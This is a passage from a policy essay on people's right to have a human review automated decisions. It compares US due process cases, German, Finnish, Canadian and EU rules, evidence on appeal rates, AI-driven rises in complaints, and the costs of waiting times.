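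The objection is more serious when software makes the decision. If the housing office's system never made a mistake, the balance in every row of the table would be negative, and the woman would have no reason under the test to expect a caseworker, however much she wanted a person to hear her.

Defenders of the *Mathews* test can reply that judges may count the wish to be heard as part of the private interest, the first of the three factors. The wording allows this, though the Court in *Mathews* described Eldridge's "sole interest" as continuing to receive the money. Defenders can also say that an office can't work out from dignity alone how much time to give each person. Two hours with a caseworker may show more respect than one, but the second hour uses money that could have paid somebody's rent, and an office that wrongly refuses a tenant is hardly treating that tenant with respect either.

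This reply is a persuasive argument against elaborate procedures for everyone, but a much weaker one against a basic hearing. It makes sense to guarantee people a chance to put their case to someone who can change the result, regardless of the calculation, and to let cost influence which other procedures they get. The Court already insists on some form of hearing, which supports this approach, but it has not had to decide whether software could conduct one.

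Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, argues that in many cases a human should have to work out and state the reasons for a decision. He accepts automated decisions in simple, low-stakes cases, such as red-light camera tickets, provided that people can appeal to a human within a reasonable time and distance. He is more worried by Nevada's plan to have generative AI use hearing transcripts and evidence to draft rulings on unemployment benefit appeals. A human referee must approve or revise each draft, but the state expected the time per ruling to fall from three hours to five minutes. Critics warn that a court might be unable to correct the referee's findings of fact, in which case a hurried approval could be final.

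Australian judges have been stricter about what a decision-maker must do personally. In *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), a minister relied on a summary of objections to a development near a site that First Nations women regarded as sacred. The court held that he had to understand the objections himself. In *Carrascalao* (2017), the minister had more than 700 pages of material and at most 43 minutes for two immigration cases, and the court found that he had not properly considered them. Pasquale wouldn't make a minister read every page, but if there are too many cases for one person to consider the main arguments, he would appoint more ministers or let other people decide.

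### A right to contest, for companies too

American due process restricts only the government, so it does not protect people against a bank or a private landlord. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) propose an individual right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on due process but also applying to private companies. They want this right in addition to audits and other controls on whole systems, which had dominated American proposals.

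They classify such rights into four basic types, using two distinctions. The law may set precise rules, such as a deadline in days, or a broader standard, such as a duty to provide suitable safeguards. It may also prescribe only a procedure, or give people substantive rights as well that help to determine who wins. The GDPR mainly sets a procedural standard, and a standard leaves an organisation a good deal of freedom to be slow, as the housing office shows.

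One of their examples, the US Fair Credit Billing Act, shows that precise rules can work for private companies on a very large scale. A credit-card holder has 60 days to dispute a charge in writing. The card company must acknowledge the dispute within 30 days and resolve it within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most. Until the dispute is resolved, the customer may withhold the disputed amount, and the company may not report it as overdue. This protects the customer in the interim without a hearing, and a company that delays waits longer for its money.

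### Germany lets the taxpayer call an official

German tax offices may issue assessments entirely by machine under section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code, unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. Taxpayers can supply that reason themselves, because section 150(7) requires the return to include a field for anything they think calls for an official. An entry there takes the return out of fully automated processing, and the taxpayer doesn't have to prove that the automated assessment would have been wrong.

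This works much like an opt-out, but it also gives the official something specific to look at, which should make each case quicker to handle than if the person had only ticked a box marked "human". The field does little for people who can't foresee the problem, though. The woman could have explained her late payment if she had known the software would misinterpret it, but she found out only when the refusal arrived.

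Officials also see some returns that nobody has flagged, because section 88(5) requires the tax authorities' risk-management systems to select a sufficient number of cases at random for a full human check. These checks can reveal errors that taxpayers don't notice, including errors in their favour.

A taxpayer who misses the field can still object within a month of the assessment, free of charge. Objecting does not normally postpone payment, but the tax office can suspend collection if there are serious doubts about the assessment or if paying would cause undue hardship.

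For social benefits, section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code also permits fully automated decisions where there is no reason to involve an official. The authority must consider important facts from the applicant that the automated procedure would miss, but the section does not require a special field for them. The woman would therefore have a right to have her explanation considered, but it would be less certain to reach a person.

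### Finland makes human correction a condition of automation

Finland added rules on automated decisions to its Administrative Procedure Act in 2023, after the parliamentary ombudsman's office criticised the tax administration for automating decisions without a proper legal basis. Section 53e permits automation where a case needs no individual judgement, or where an official has already made that judgement. The system must follow rules that people have written in advance, which excludes software that develops its own criteria from data.

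Under section 53f, the authority may generally automate a decision about someone only if that person can request a correction free of charge and a human decides the request. Decisions that simply grant what the person asked for are exempt, which is sensible because few people would want a human to reconsider them.

Finland has an unusual answer to the cost objection, because an authority may automate decisions only if it offers free human review. It therefore can't keep the savings from automation and abolish the review as too expensive. It could still save money by letting review requests pile up. The act requires authorities to handle them promptly but doesn't specify a number of days, and an applicant refused by an automated decision receives nothing while she waits.

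### Canada assigns humans by the system's impact

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to assess each system before using it and assign it one of four impact levels. At the lower two, where the effects are likely to be reversible and fairly short, a system may decide without direct human involvement. At the upper two, people must intervene at specified points and a human must make the final decision, whether or not the person affected asks for this.

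According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive also covers systems that only assist an official who makes the final decision. A department therefore can't avoid the directive by adding a token human, as it might under a law limited to "solely" automated decisions.

But a department sets the level for a whole system rather than for each applicant. It might classify the effects of refusing rent help as reversible and brief, because most applicants can apply again or appeal, and the machine could then refuse the woman even if she was about to be evicted. *Mathews* has the same weakness, since the Court designed its test for "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". A system-wide rule needs some way for a person in unusual trouble to reach a human.

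The directive's 2023 text requires departments to offer any existing means of challenging a decision, but does not create new ones. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that these means be "timely, effective, and easy to access", and that departments record each time a human overrides a system. These records would help expose rubber-stamping, because an official who has approved 10,000 recommendations in a row has probably stopped reading them. The government amended the directive in June 2025, and its *Progress on AI in government* lists better testing, better monitoring and stronger accountability of senior officials among the improvements.

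### Who asks, who pays and who waits

| Rule | How a human becomes involved | Charge to the person | Position in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Goldberg*, welfare | Recipient asks before payments stop | None | Payments continue |
| Germany, tax | Taxpayer fills in the field, or the office selects the case | None | The assessment waits, and so does any refund |
| Finland, automated decisions | Person requests a correction afterwards | None | A refused applicant receives nothing |
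| Canada, upper two levels | Automatically, in every case | None | No general protection |
| EU, GDPR | Before the decision where the ban applies, otherwise on request | None, with narrow exceptions | No general protection |

None of these rules requires ordinary applicants to pay for a human decision-maker, although people who go on to court may face fees. But the newer rules protect people much less than *Goldberg* does while they wait for a human to decide.

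*Goldberg*'s solution doesn't work for a new applicant, who has no payments to continue. The nearest equivalent would be a provisional payment if the office missed a fixed deadline for its review. Some of that money would go to people who turned out not to qualify, and the office might never recover it. But the office could avoid most of the expense by deciding on time.

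## Overuse: the argument for limits and the evidence for it

The main argument for limiting the right to a human decision is that no office will ever have enough caseworkers to handle every request on time. A human decision costs more than a machine's, and if applicants pay nothing for it, they will ask for one however weak their cases are. Weak requests will then take caseworkers' time away from strong ones. On this view, limits protect the people the right is meant to help, those with good claims, from longer waits or worse reviews.

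An article in The Economist, partly reprinted by the Living Library, describes the danger as a "tragedy of the commons". AI makes it easy for anyone to challenge a parking ticket, and each person gains by doing so, but everyone loses if the state can no longer cope. The argument holds if its premises are true, but some have much better support than others.

### When a request counts as overuse

Overuse means asking for a human decision when the request is too unlikely to correct an error, or serve another purpose of the right, to justify the reviewer's time. This is different from high use. If faulty software wrongly refuses 50,000 people and they all ask for a caseworker, the office will be overwhelmed, but every request is justified. A man who sends in the same hopeless request every week is overusing the right even if the caseworkers have time to spare.

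The invented figures from the *Mathews* example give an idea of how small a prospect is too small. Suppose a review takes 45 minutes, which costs £30 at £40 an hour. As before, a caseworker corrects 80% of the wrong refusals, sparing each tenant £1,500 of harm, and mistakenly overturns 5% of the right ones, at a cost of £1,000 each. If *p* is the chance that a refusal was wrong, reviewing it is worthwhile when

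*p* × 0.8 × £1,500 > £30 + (1 − *p*) × 0.05 × £1,000

This is true when *p* is above 6.4%, or about one in sixteen. So if one request in ten is justified and nobody can tell beforehand which one, none of the ten is overuse, even though the office was right to refuse nine of the people who made them. An official who sees nine requests in ten fail may well feel that people are wasting her time.

The threshold for overuse depends on the stakes and on what the right is for. If a dispute is about £15 and a review costs £30, the review costs more than correcting the mistake is worth, even if the case is strong. But if the right exists partly to give people a hearing, a man accused of hiding his wages isn't overusing it, however small his chance of overturning the finding.

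### What a human costs

Human decisions will probably remain more expensive than automated ones, though the gap may narrow. The consultancy Gartner (2026) predicts that by 2030 resolving a customer-service problem with generative AI will cost more than $3, which is more than many companies pay for an offshore human agent. Answering a customer's question is usually much simpler than deciding whether someone qualifies for a benefit. But even if the forecast is right and the same price applied to automated benefit decisions, a £30 human review would cost many times more.

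Whether an office can afford the right depends on how many people ask for a review, as well as on the cost of each one. Suppose a national benefits office makes 1,000,000 decisions a year, of which 200,000 go against the applicant. Suppose also that each review takes 45 minutes and a reviewer works 1,500 hours a year.

| Share of refused people who ask | Reviews | Hours | Reviewers needed | Staff cost at £40 an hour |
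|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10,000 | 7,500 | 5 | £300,000 |
| 50% | 100,000 | 75,000 | 50 | £3 million |
| 100% | 200,000 | 150,000 | 100 | £6 million |

Now suppose the office has hired five reviewers, expecting 5% to ask for a review, but 50% do. At the normal pace, the reviewers can handle 10,000 of the 100,000 requests. The office could let the other 90,000 wait, which would leave a nine-year backlog after one year. It could charge a price high enough to make 90,000 people give up, or exclude them by some rule, such as a minimum stake. Or it could review everyone in the same 7,500 hours, which leaves four and a half minutes for each file. It could also mix these methods, but without more staff it can't review every request at the normal pace and on time. If it announces no limit, the limit in practice will most likely be a queue or a hasty review.

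The number of reviewers is not fixed, however. Fifty reviewers would cost £3 for each of the million decisions. If officials used to spend half an hour on every application, the old system cost £20 million in staff time. The office could then pay for the fifty reviewers out of the savings from automation and keep most of those savings.

Real institutions have expanded in this way. The Pensions Ombudsman, which settles disputes about British pensions, received 14% more applications in its latest year, according to Pensions Age's *TPO has ‘most productive’ year on record*. It had increased the number of cases it closed by 63% since it began reviewing its working methods two years earlier, and the government has agreed to pay for more caseworkers. Even so, it described rising demand as an obstacle to shorter waits. Australia's Fair Work Commission, a tribunal for workplace disputes, instead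 faces funding cuts while its caseload grows, according to QLS Proctor's *Fair Work Commission president reveals perfect storm as AI funding cuts hit* (2026).

### How many people ask

In theory, almost everyone should ask for a free review. In the example above, even someone who does not qualify has a 5% chance that the caseworker will mistakenly pay them £1,000, so asking is worth £50 on average. An honest person might not take advantage of this, but many refused applicants sincerely believe they qualify.

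In practice most people don't ask for a review, at least in American health insurance, which has some of the best data. Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans for older and disabled people under the federal Medicare programme, often require a doctor to get the insurer's approval before treatment. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health-policy research organisation KFF, found that insurers refused 4.1 million of these requests in full or in part. Patients and doctors appealed against only 11.5% of the refusals, or about 470,000, and the insurers then changed 80.7% of those decisions.

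The figures show how often people challenge an institution that refuses them something important. They do not measure requests for human review of automated decisions, because both humans and software make the decisions being challenged. If refused applicants at the invented benefits office asked for review at the same rate, it would need between eleven and twelve reviewers instead of fifty.

In KFF's more recent figures, for 2025, insurers reversed 67% of the Medicare Advantage refusals that people appealed (*Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain*, 2026). These figures cover only the largest insurers and leave out urgent requests. The insurers did not have to publish the number of appeals, so the figures can't show whether people had begun to appeal more often.

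A low appeal rate does not always come with a high success rate. KFF reports that in traditional Medicare, which the government runs and which requires advance approval for far fewer services, people appealed 6.4% of refusals in 2022 and won only 28.7% of those appeals.

Surveys suggest much greater demand, but they measure how many people want a right, not how many plan to use it. Most people who want a right to a jury trial, for example, never expect to need one. SurveyUSA questioned 2,122 American adults online in spring 2026 for Johns Hopkins University, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. More than 73% wanted a legal right to interact with a real person in medicine, courts, schools and benefits offices, and 79% wanted one when an AI "decides against you" (The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026)). A right to "interact" with someone may also mean only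 human contact, which costs less than a human decision.

Customers seem to make the same distinction. In a Gartner (2026) survey of 3,566 customers, 87% said that companies using generative AI must let them reach a human. But customers were also becoming more comfortable with AI solving their problems, and objected mainly when it kept them from reaching a person.

Gartner expects that a legal right to a human would increase demand. It predicts that by 2028, new rules on AI will raise the volume of customer service that involves a human by 30%, because customers will ask for a human "by default" (Gartner). Gartner, which sells advice on running customer service, does not explain in its announcement how it reached the figure. The forecast suggests a need for more staff, but gives little reason to expect the system to collapse. Even if requests to the benefits office rose by 30%, from 10,000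 to 13,000, it would need only one or two more reviewers.

Low demand may also reflect ignorance, as the Dutch survey mentioned earlier suggests, and could rise as more people learn of the right.

### Why most appeals can succeed when most refusals are right

Patients are more likely to appeal a refusal when the treatment matters a great deal, when their doctor is willing to help, or when the mistake is obvious. Because the people who appeal are not a random sample, the Medicare figures don't show that insurers are wrong about four in five of all refusals.

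To find the error rate, somebody has to check refusals that nobody has appealed. For *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) checked a random sample of 250 refusals from one week in June 2019. Coding experts examined every file, and doctors looked at the medical records in some of them. The inspector general estimated that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules.

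In the same year, people appealed against 7.5% of refusals, and insurers changed more than 80% of the decisions they reconsidered. Out of 1,000 refusals, that means people appealed against 75 and won at least 60 times. If the same share of all refusals were wrong, there would be 800 mistakes, but the estimate from the random sample is about 130. Even if each successful appeal corrected one of those 130 mistakes, about 70 people still went without care that the rules entitled them to. The number could be higher, because some appeals succeed when the doctor sends in a missing document, and the insurer may have been right to refuse without it. Advisory Board (2022) reports that insurers reversed only about 3% of refusals to approve treatment, which would leave about 100 mistakes uncorrected.

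These figures also suggest that insurers might have had just as much work if everyone with good grounds to appeal, and no one else, had done so. If 13% of the 4.1 million refusals in 2024 were mistaken, about 530,000 patients had good grounds, which is more than the roughly 470,000 appeals made. However, the error rate may have changed since 2019, and a sample of 250 leaves several percentage points of uncertainty.

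The success rate also depends on the reviewer. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case automatically goes to an independent body. KFF cites the inspector general's suggestion that this makes insurers look more carefully at the first appeal. This may help explain why insurers reversed 67% of refusals in Medicare Advantage but only 47% in Medicaid managed care, where independent review isn't automatic. An office that wanted to show that people were overusing the right could therefore review their cases badly, since all requests look unfounded if a caseworker rejects every one.

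Complaints can look stronger than they are when the reviewer screens them first. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about English councils and care providers, upheld 83% of the 4,441 complaints it investigated in detail in 2024–25 (Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Ombudsman publishes Annual Report and Accounts 2024-25*). But it dealt with 22,010 complaints and enquiries that year, so it upheld about one in six of those. Neither figure is the share of complaints with merit, because the ombudsman turns some away without deciding whether they are justified, for example because they came too early.

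### What happens when AI writes the request

People who appeal today have to find the form, understand the rules and write an argument. *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026), by the British civic-technology charity mySociety, calls this rationing through friction. Many people stay away because a process takes time or expertise, so the institution never has to refuse them. A chatbot removes much of that friction, and may offer to draft a complaint before the person has thought of making one. The low appeal rates in the Medicare data may therefore be a poor predictor of future rates.

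The most striking case so far is the Fair Work Commission, where applications rose from slightly more than 30,000 a year until about 2023 to 44,075 in 2024–25. It received almost as many in the first ten months of the following year (Fair Work Commission's *General Manager statement* (2026)). Its president, Justice Adam Hatcher, considers it "the only reasonable inference" that the main cause is the growing use of AI by potential litigants. When he tried ChatGPT, it produced an unfair-dismissal application and a witness statement in less than ten minutes, although it made up some of the facts (iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*).

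Complaints to ombudsmen have also risen steeply. The Public Services Ombudsman for Wales received 27% more in 2025–26 than the year before, and complaints to the Legal Ombudsman about lawyers in England and Wales rose by 37% (Solicitor News' *Legal Ombudsman hit by 37% surge in complaints*). Complaints to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman rose by 33%, with those about benefits and tax up 65% (Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Devolution is a once-in-a-generation chance to fix broken public services*).

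In *Will AI Create a Caseload Problem for Justice?*, Tomlinson and Meers (2026) say it is not yet clear whether, where or how far AI is responsible for this, and point out that new laws and local conditions also affect how many people bring cases. Computer Weekly notes that British benefit appeals have risen by more than 60% since the first AI tools for benefit claimants appeared in 2022, but something else may have caused the rise. Amerdeep Clarke, the local government ombudsman, sees the growth in complaints as a sign that councils are failing to meet residents' needs. In *Demand across the public service ombudsman landscape* (2025), Britain's Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman (PHSO) lists AI alongside worse services and greater public awareness, and says the causes remain "insufficiently understood".

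The way AI raises demand matters as much as the amount. According to Tomlinson and Meers, a chatbot might tell people about a right they had never heard of, help them see that their problem has a legal remedy, or spare them the trouble of writing. If the woman with two jobs learns from a chatbot that she can challenge the refusal, her request reduces underuse. A chatbot that invents a reason for someone who has none adds to overuse, but the totals count both requests equally.

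A better test is whether the extra requests merit investigation as often as the earlier ones. The European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, dealt with 3,490 complaints in 2025, up from 2,264 in 2024, and partly attributes the rise to AI tools that recommend the office. Inquiries rose from 415 to 492. That is about 6 additional inquiries for every 100 additional complaints, compared with about 18 per 100 in 2024. Similarly, complaints about English councils grew by a third, while the number that the English ombudsman investigated fell slightly, to 4,335 (Local Government Lawyer's *Ombudsman calls devolution and reorganisation “once-in-a-generation” chance to fix public services*).

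This is the best evidence that easier access attracts weaker requests, but an ombudsman with the same number of investigators will carry out about the same number of investigations, however good the new complaints are. To tell whether weaker complaints or limited staff explain the result, somebody would have to investigate a random sample of the complaints that the ombudsmen turned away, as the American inspector general did with refusals.

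### Whether weak requests crowd out strong ones

A weak request does little harm to anyone else if a reviewer can recognise it quickly. Suppose 100,000 people ask the benefits office for a review. A five-minute first look at each file would take about 8,300 hours. If 20,000 cases then seemed arguable and got a full review, the office would need about 16 reviewers altogether, compared with 50 if it gave every case a full review. But if well-written AI drafts made 60,000 cases seem arguable, it would need about 36 reviewers.

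Hatcher believes something like this is happening in his tribunal. According to iTnews, he said that cases without reasonable prospects had become harder to identify and dispose of, which left less capacity for people with good cases. The tribunal had already begun to miss its target for decisions within twelve weeks. Rebecca Hilsenrath, chief executive of the PHSO, gave British MPs a similar account in March 2026. She said that caseworkers who reject a complaint may receive a 20-page challenge half an hour later, often citing irrelevant law. The PHSO expected about 3,400 cases to be waiting for a caseworker by the end of the month, and about 5,500 a year later if demand kept growing (Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *The work and performance of the PHSO* (2026)).

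But Hilsenrath also said that AI adds real value by helping people complain, and the ombudsman, Paula Sussex, told the same committee that her office at least partly upholds around 60% of cases. Many people in that queue are therefore waiting behind others with equally good cases. A limit that discouraged only weak requests would shorten their wait less than one might expect from the length of the queue, and one that discouraged people at random would remove more good cases than bad ones.

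Weak requests can crowd out strong ones, but that alone does not justify limiting access. The office might do better to hire reviewers, sort requests more carefully or make fewer mistakes in its initial decisions. mySociety argues that an office that still can't handle the demand should choose openly whom to put first, using criteria that fit the purpose of the service, because an unplanned limit tends to favour people with more resources.

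mySociety also recommends making one person's request useful to others. If 500 tenants ask for a caseworker because of the same software fault, reviewing their cases separately would take 375 hours. Correcting the software after the first few files would save most of that time, and would also help tenants who never asked.

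## Longer waiting times as a limit

An office that won't hire more reviewers but doesn't want to turn people away can let them wait. Delay is the easiest limit to introduce, and the hardest to hold anyone responsible for, because nobody has to pass a law or announce a policy.

Most delays come from a shortage of caseworkers. An office could also delay reviews on purpose, for example by telling caseworkers not to open a file until six weeks after the request. That order would not make any review cheaper, so it could save money only by making some people give up. A legal maximum, by contrast, limits how long the office may take.

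A wait caused by a staff shortage can be hard to tell from a deliberate one, because managers who notice that a long queue keeps requests down may leave posts vacant. An office that blames a shortage should be able to show that it has tried to recruit. One that uses the wait to reduce requests should instead be able to show that waiting deters weak requests more than strong ones.

### How a queue reduces demand

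Suppose the national benefits office in the earlier example still has five reviewers, who can handle 10,000 requests a year, but receives 12,000 a year. At the end of the first year, 2,000 people are waiting, and anyone who joins the queue then will wait about 10 weeks. After three years, the backlog is 6,000 and the wait is about 31 weeks. A sixth reviewer, at £60,000 a year, would have prevented this backlog.

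This calculation assumes that nobody gives up. In *A Theory of Rationing by Waiting*, Barzel (1974) treats waiting as a substitute for paying money. When something is scarce and free, the queue lengthens until enough people decide that it isn't worth the time. *Allocation of goods through non-price mechanisms* (Alderman, 1987) likewise models the wait as rising, like a flexible price, until demand matches supply. If each extra week of waiting puts off 100 people a year, the benefits office's queue stops growing at 20 weeks, because by then 2,000 people a year no longer ask. The office then receives 10,000 requests a year and completes 10,000 reviews, so nobody could tell from these figures that it needs a sixth reviewer.

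In the simplest version of the theory, people give up their time to stand in line, whereas people on a waiting list can get on with their lives. A man with savings can leave a hopeless claim on the list for 20 weeks and lose almost nothing. The woman with two jobs has a better case but more reason to give up, because she can't cover her rent for that long. She may borrow or move in with relatives, and by the time a caseworker opens her file, a correction may come too late to save her flat.

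Some economists nevertheless defend hurdles of this kind. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, call a burden an "ordeal" if people must bear it to qualify for help and it benefits nobody else. In their example, one person would gain 100 units of wellbeing from a payment and another only 10. An ordeal that reduces each person's wellbeing by 11 units deters the second person and leaves the first with a gain of 89. Eyal and Herlitz list long waiting times, travel and form-filling as ordeals in healthcare.

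The figures from the last section show how an ordeal could work in the benefits office. Someone who doesn't qualify could expect to gain £50 on average from a free review, because of the small chance of a mistaken approval. Someone the software wrongly refused could expect to gain £1,200. If asking for a review took £60 worth of trouble, only the second person would ask for one. But this works only if people know roughly how good their cases are, and if asking is about equally hard for both of them.

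Nichols and Zeckhauser themselves conclude that such restrictions must burden impostors substantially more than the people the programme is meant for. A wait for a benefit review often burdens the intended recipients more. Even for ordinary queues, the theory is ambiguous about whether rich or poor people bear the greater burden. In *Ordeal Mechanisms in Targeting*, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues point out that an hour spent applying costs a rich person more money but may reduce a poor person's wellbeing more.

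An ordeal that sorts people well on average can be cruel in a particular case. Nichols and Zeckhauser discuss a girl with encephalitis who preferred to be at home, although Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes, would pay for her care only in hospital. President Reagan had the rule waived for her. Nichols and Zeckhauser accept the exception but suggest that the rule may still be efficient overall. Most people stuck in a queue can't expect a similar exception.

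### What the wait costs

Suppose the software stops someone's benefit of £90 a week, and she asks for a human to decide. The table shows what happens under the two waiting times in the example.

| Wait for a reviewer | She qualifies, and payments stop | She qualifies, and payments continue | She doesn't qualify, and payments continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks | £900 short until the decision | No loss | Office pays £900 it didn't owe |
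| 31 weeks | £2,790 short until the decision | No loss | Office pays £2,790 it didn't owe |

If she wins, the office should pay her the arrears, but that money won't undo an eviction or refund the interest on a loan. With interim protection, she avoids those losses, and delay again costs the office far more than extra staff would. If nine in ten of the 10,000 people it reviews each year don't qualify, a 31-week wait costs it about £25 million a year, compared with £60,000 for a sixth reviewer.

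Interim protection means that long waits encourage weak requests instead of deterring them. Someone with a hopeless case can keep £90 a week for 31 weeks just by asking for a review. The office could demand the money back afterwards, but that would discourage honest people who aren't sure they will win. Keeping the wait short is safer, since someone who doesn't qualify would gain only £180 from a two-week wait.

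### Whether hurdles put off the right people

The best evidence in favour of hurdles comes from an Indonesian programme that pays very poor families about $130 a year for six years. *Self-Targeting* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in 400 villages during the programme's expansion in 2011. In randomly chosen villages, families who wanted the money had to travel to a registration site, queue, and answer questions about their possessions. In the others, officials followed the usual procedure of listing families who might be poor, visiting them at home and enrolling those who passed the same test.

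Requiring families to apply directed the money to poorer people. Recipients in the application villages consumed 21% less per person than recipients in the other villages, and the very poorest were twice as likely to receive the money. Alatas and colleagues attribute this mainly to better-off families not applying because they expected to fail the test.

However, only about 60% of the very poor applied. They still did better than the very poor in the other villages, because the usual procedure missed even more of them. The researchers also varied the distance to the registration site. A longer journey reduced applications but did not discourage the better-off any more than the poor, so although a small hurdle helped, a bigger one brought no further benefit.

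Evidence from the United States is less encouraging. In *Who Is Screened Out?*, Deshpande and Li (2019) studied the effects of closing 118 local Social Security Administration offices, which help people apply for disability benefits but don't judge their medical claims. They compared areas that had just lost an office with areas that would lose one several years later. Applications fell by 10%, but the number of people awarded benefits fell by 16%.

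Each postcode area had 3.3 fewer applications and 2.6 fewer awards a quarter. If officials' standards stayed the same, almost four in five of the people who gave up would have qualified, compared with about half of all applicants. The closures most affected people with moderately severe conditions and little education.

At neighbouring offices, the wait for people who walked in rose by only about five minutes and the time to process an application by about three and a half days. Deshpande and Li nevertheless attribute 54% of the fall in applications to congestion at those offices, and 4% to the longer drive. They estimate that the closures cost society 5.4 times as much as they saved. That estimate depends on the government's own standard of who deserves help. If only the most severely disabled people count as deserving, the closures did more good than harm.

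The two studies are compatible because they concern different kinds of application. An Indonesian family could guess whether it would pass a test about its house and motorbike, and applying took half a day at most. An American disability claim involves medical records and long forms, and the people who most need help may be the least able to manage alone. A request for human review could resemble either. If refusal letters explain how the income was calculated, the woman can see that the software counted two payments in one month and that she has a good case, while a neighbour who really does earn too much can see that his is weak. If the only reason given is "income too high", neither can judge, and a hurdle will stop people more or less at random.

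Neither experiment tested a wait of several months. Alatas and colleagues cite a closer case, a 1991 paper by Parsons on delays in American disability insurance. When delays were longer, the remaining applicants were more likely to die in the following years, which suggests that the delays had discouraged healthier people. From the government's point of view, the delays sorted people correctly, but they also made the sickest applicants wait longer for money they needed.

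### Hearings that came too late

American disability claimants have a right to a hearing within a reasonable time, but in *Heckler v. Day* (1984) the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that judges could not enforce it with statewide deadlines. A court in Vermont had found the delays unreasonable, set deadlines for every disputed disability claim in the state, and ordered the government to pay interim benefits whenever it missed one. The government did not dispute before the Supreme Court that the delays had broken the law. The Court struck down the deadlines because Congress had repeatedly considered fixed limits and declined to enact them, partly out of concern that rushed officials would decide badly. Judges could still help individuals who had waited too long.

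The worry about hurried decisions is reasonable, because a deadline without more staff may just replace a long wait with a short review, and the person may not notice until the answer arrives. But after the ruling, claimants as a group had a right to a timely hearing with no deadline they could enforce.

Medicare law gives patients and hospitals who appeal the right to a decision from an administrative law judge within 90 days. In the 2010s, a surge in payment disputes, most of them from hospitals, pushed the average wait above three years. Anyone who had waited 90 days could move on to the next stage of appeal, but that usually meant giving up the hearing, the main thing they had been waiting for.

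The American Hospital Association sued in 2014. A judge ordered the government to clear the backlog in annual steps, but in 2017 an appeals court set the order aside because the judge had not first established that the government could lawfully comply. Congress then provided more money for the appeals system. In 2018 the judge set new targets, and by 2022 the backlog had fallen by more than four-fifths. The legal deadline was useful because it gave the hospitals grounds to sue, but to make it effective they still needed several years, good lawyers and additional public money, none of which is available to a tenant with one refused claim.

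### Mandatory reconsideration in Britain

Since 2013, most people in Britain who disagree with a benefit decision have had to ask the Department for Work and Pensions to review it, a step called mandatory reconsideration, before they can appeal to an independent tribunal. Claimants normally have one month to ask, but the law sets no deadline for the department to answer. People make many of the original decisions, so the figures show what happens when claimants wait for another human, whether or not a machine decided first.

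The median wait was 53 days for Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes, and 72 days for children's disability benefit, according to a minister's answer of 1 December in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026).

Waits for Personal Independence Payment (PIP), the main disability benefit for adults of working age, have fallen quickly. In a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Personal Independence Payment*, the government said the median fell from 87 days in October 2025 to 79 in January 2026 as it added decision-makers. Benefits and Work's *PIP assessments continue to get tougher* reports that it was 43 days by April. In that quarter officials received 74,000 requests and dealt with 91,000.

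Officials changed the award in 26% of those cases, compared with 28% over the last five years, according to the official statistics in *Personal Independence Payment* (2026). So there is little sign that they halved the wait by rejecting people faster. This is good evidence that waits for a human decision often result from staffing choices, and that a government can shorten them within months.

Claimants who go on to the tribunal wait much longer. Benefit appeals that ended between April and June 2026 had taken an average of 37 weeks, according to *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). IFS's *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?* gives an average of 18 weeks at the beginning of 2013. A PIP claimant who waits 43 days for a reconsideration and then 37 weeks for the tribunal gets an independent decision after about ten months. Someone who loses £90 a week would be almost £3,900 short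 by then.

People who appeal now will probably wait even longer, because the published average covers only finished cases. The tribunal had 129,000 open benefit cases at the end of June, though it thinks this figure may be about 5,000 too high. It received 46,000 cases during the quarter and closed 31,000. At that rate of closure, it would need about a year to clear those open cases.

Many of the people who wait for an appeal are right to challenge the decision. The tribunal changed the decision in the claimant's favour in 60% of the benefit cases it decided at a hearing, and in 67% of those about PIP. The department also conceded before the hearing in 19% of appeals against first PIP decisions, and in 45% of appeals against decisions made when it reviewed an existing award. The department had already reconsidered all these cases once. Some claimants may have sent new evidence in the meantime,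 but reconsideration is working badly when it leaves so many mistakes until the appeal.

The tribunal overturned only 3% of all first decisions after a PIP assessment. The government can cite this figure in reply, but doing so assumes that the department was right about everyone who never appealed. Over the last five years, only about a third of completed reconsiderations of first decisions led to an appeal. Officials changed the award in 28% of reconsiderations overall, so roughly two in five people seem to have got no change and not appealed. Some of them probably accepted that they didn't qualify, while others may have run out of energy or money, but the statistics don't separate the two groups.

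The effect of a wait also depends on what the claimant lives on in the meantime. In 2020 the High Court ruled on the case of Michael Connor, who had lost Employment and Support Allowance, a benefit for people too ill to work. He could have been paid while he appealed, but not while he waited for the reconsideration required before an appeal. The court held that this was a disproportionate restriction on access to a court for claimants in his position, so the department could no longer make them wait for a reconsideration without payment before they could appeal.

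### Laws that set a maximum

Some recent laws set a fixed limit on the wait. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, covers people who find work through apps such as Uber's. If a company suspends a driver's account, the driver can ask for a review, and the company must reply in writing, with reasons, within two weeks. That is about half the time the GDPR normally allows. If the decision infringed the driver's rights, the company must correct it, or pay compensation if it can't. Losing two weeks of fares is still serious, but much less so than losing 31 weeks of them.

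California's AB 1609 requires businesses with annual revenue above $500 million to let customers ask for a human agent during business hours. They must make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes or else schedule an appointment within one business day. Governor Newsom signed both this bill and SB 947, the bill on automated discipline and dismissal, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026).

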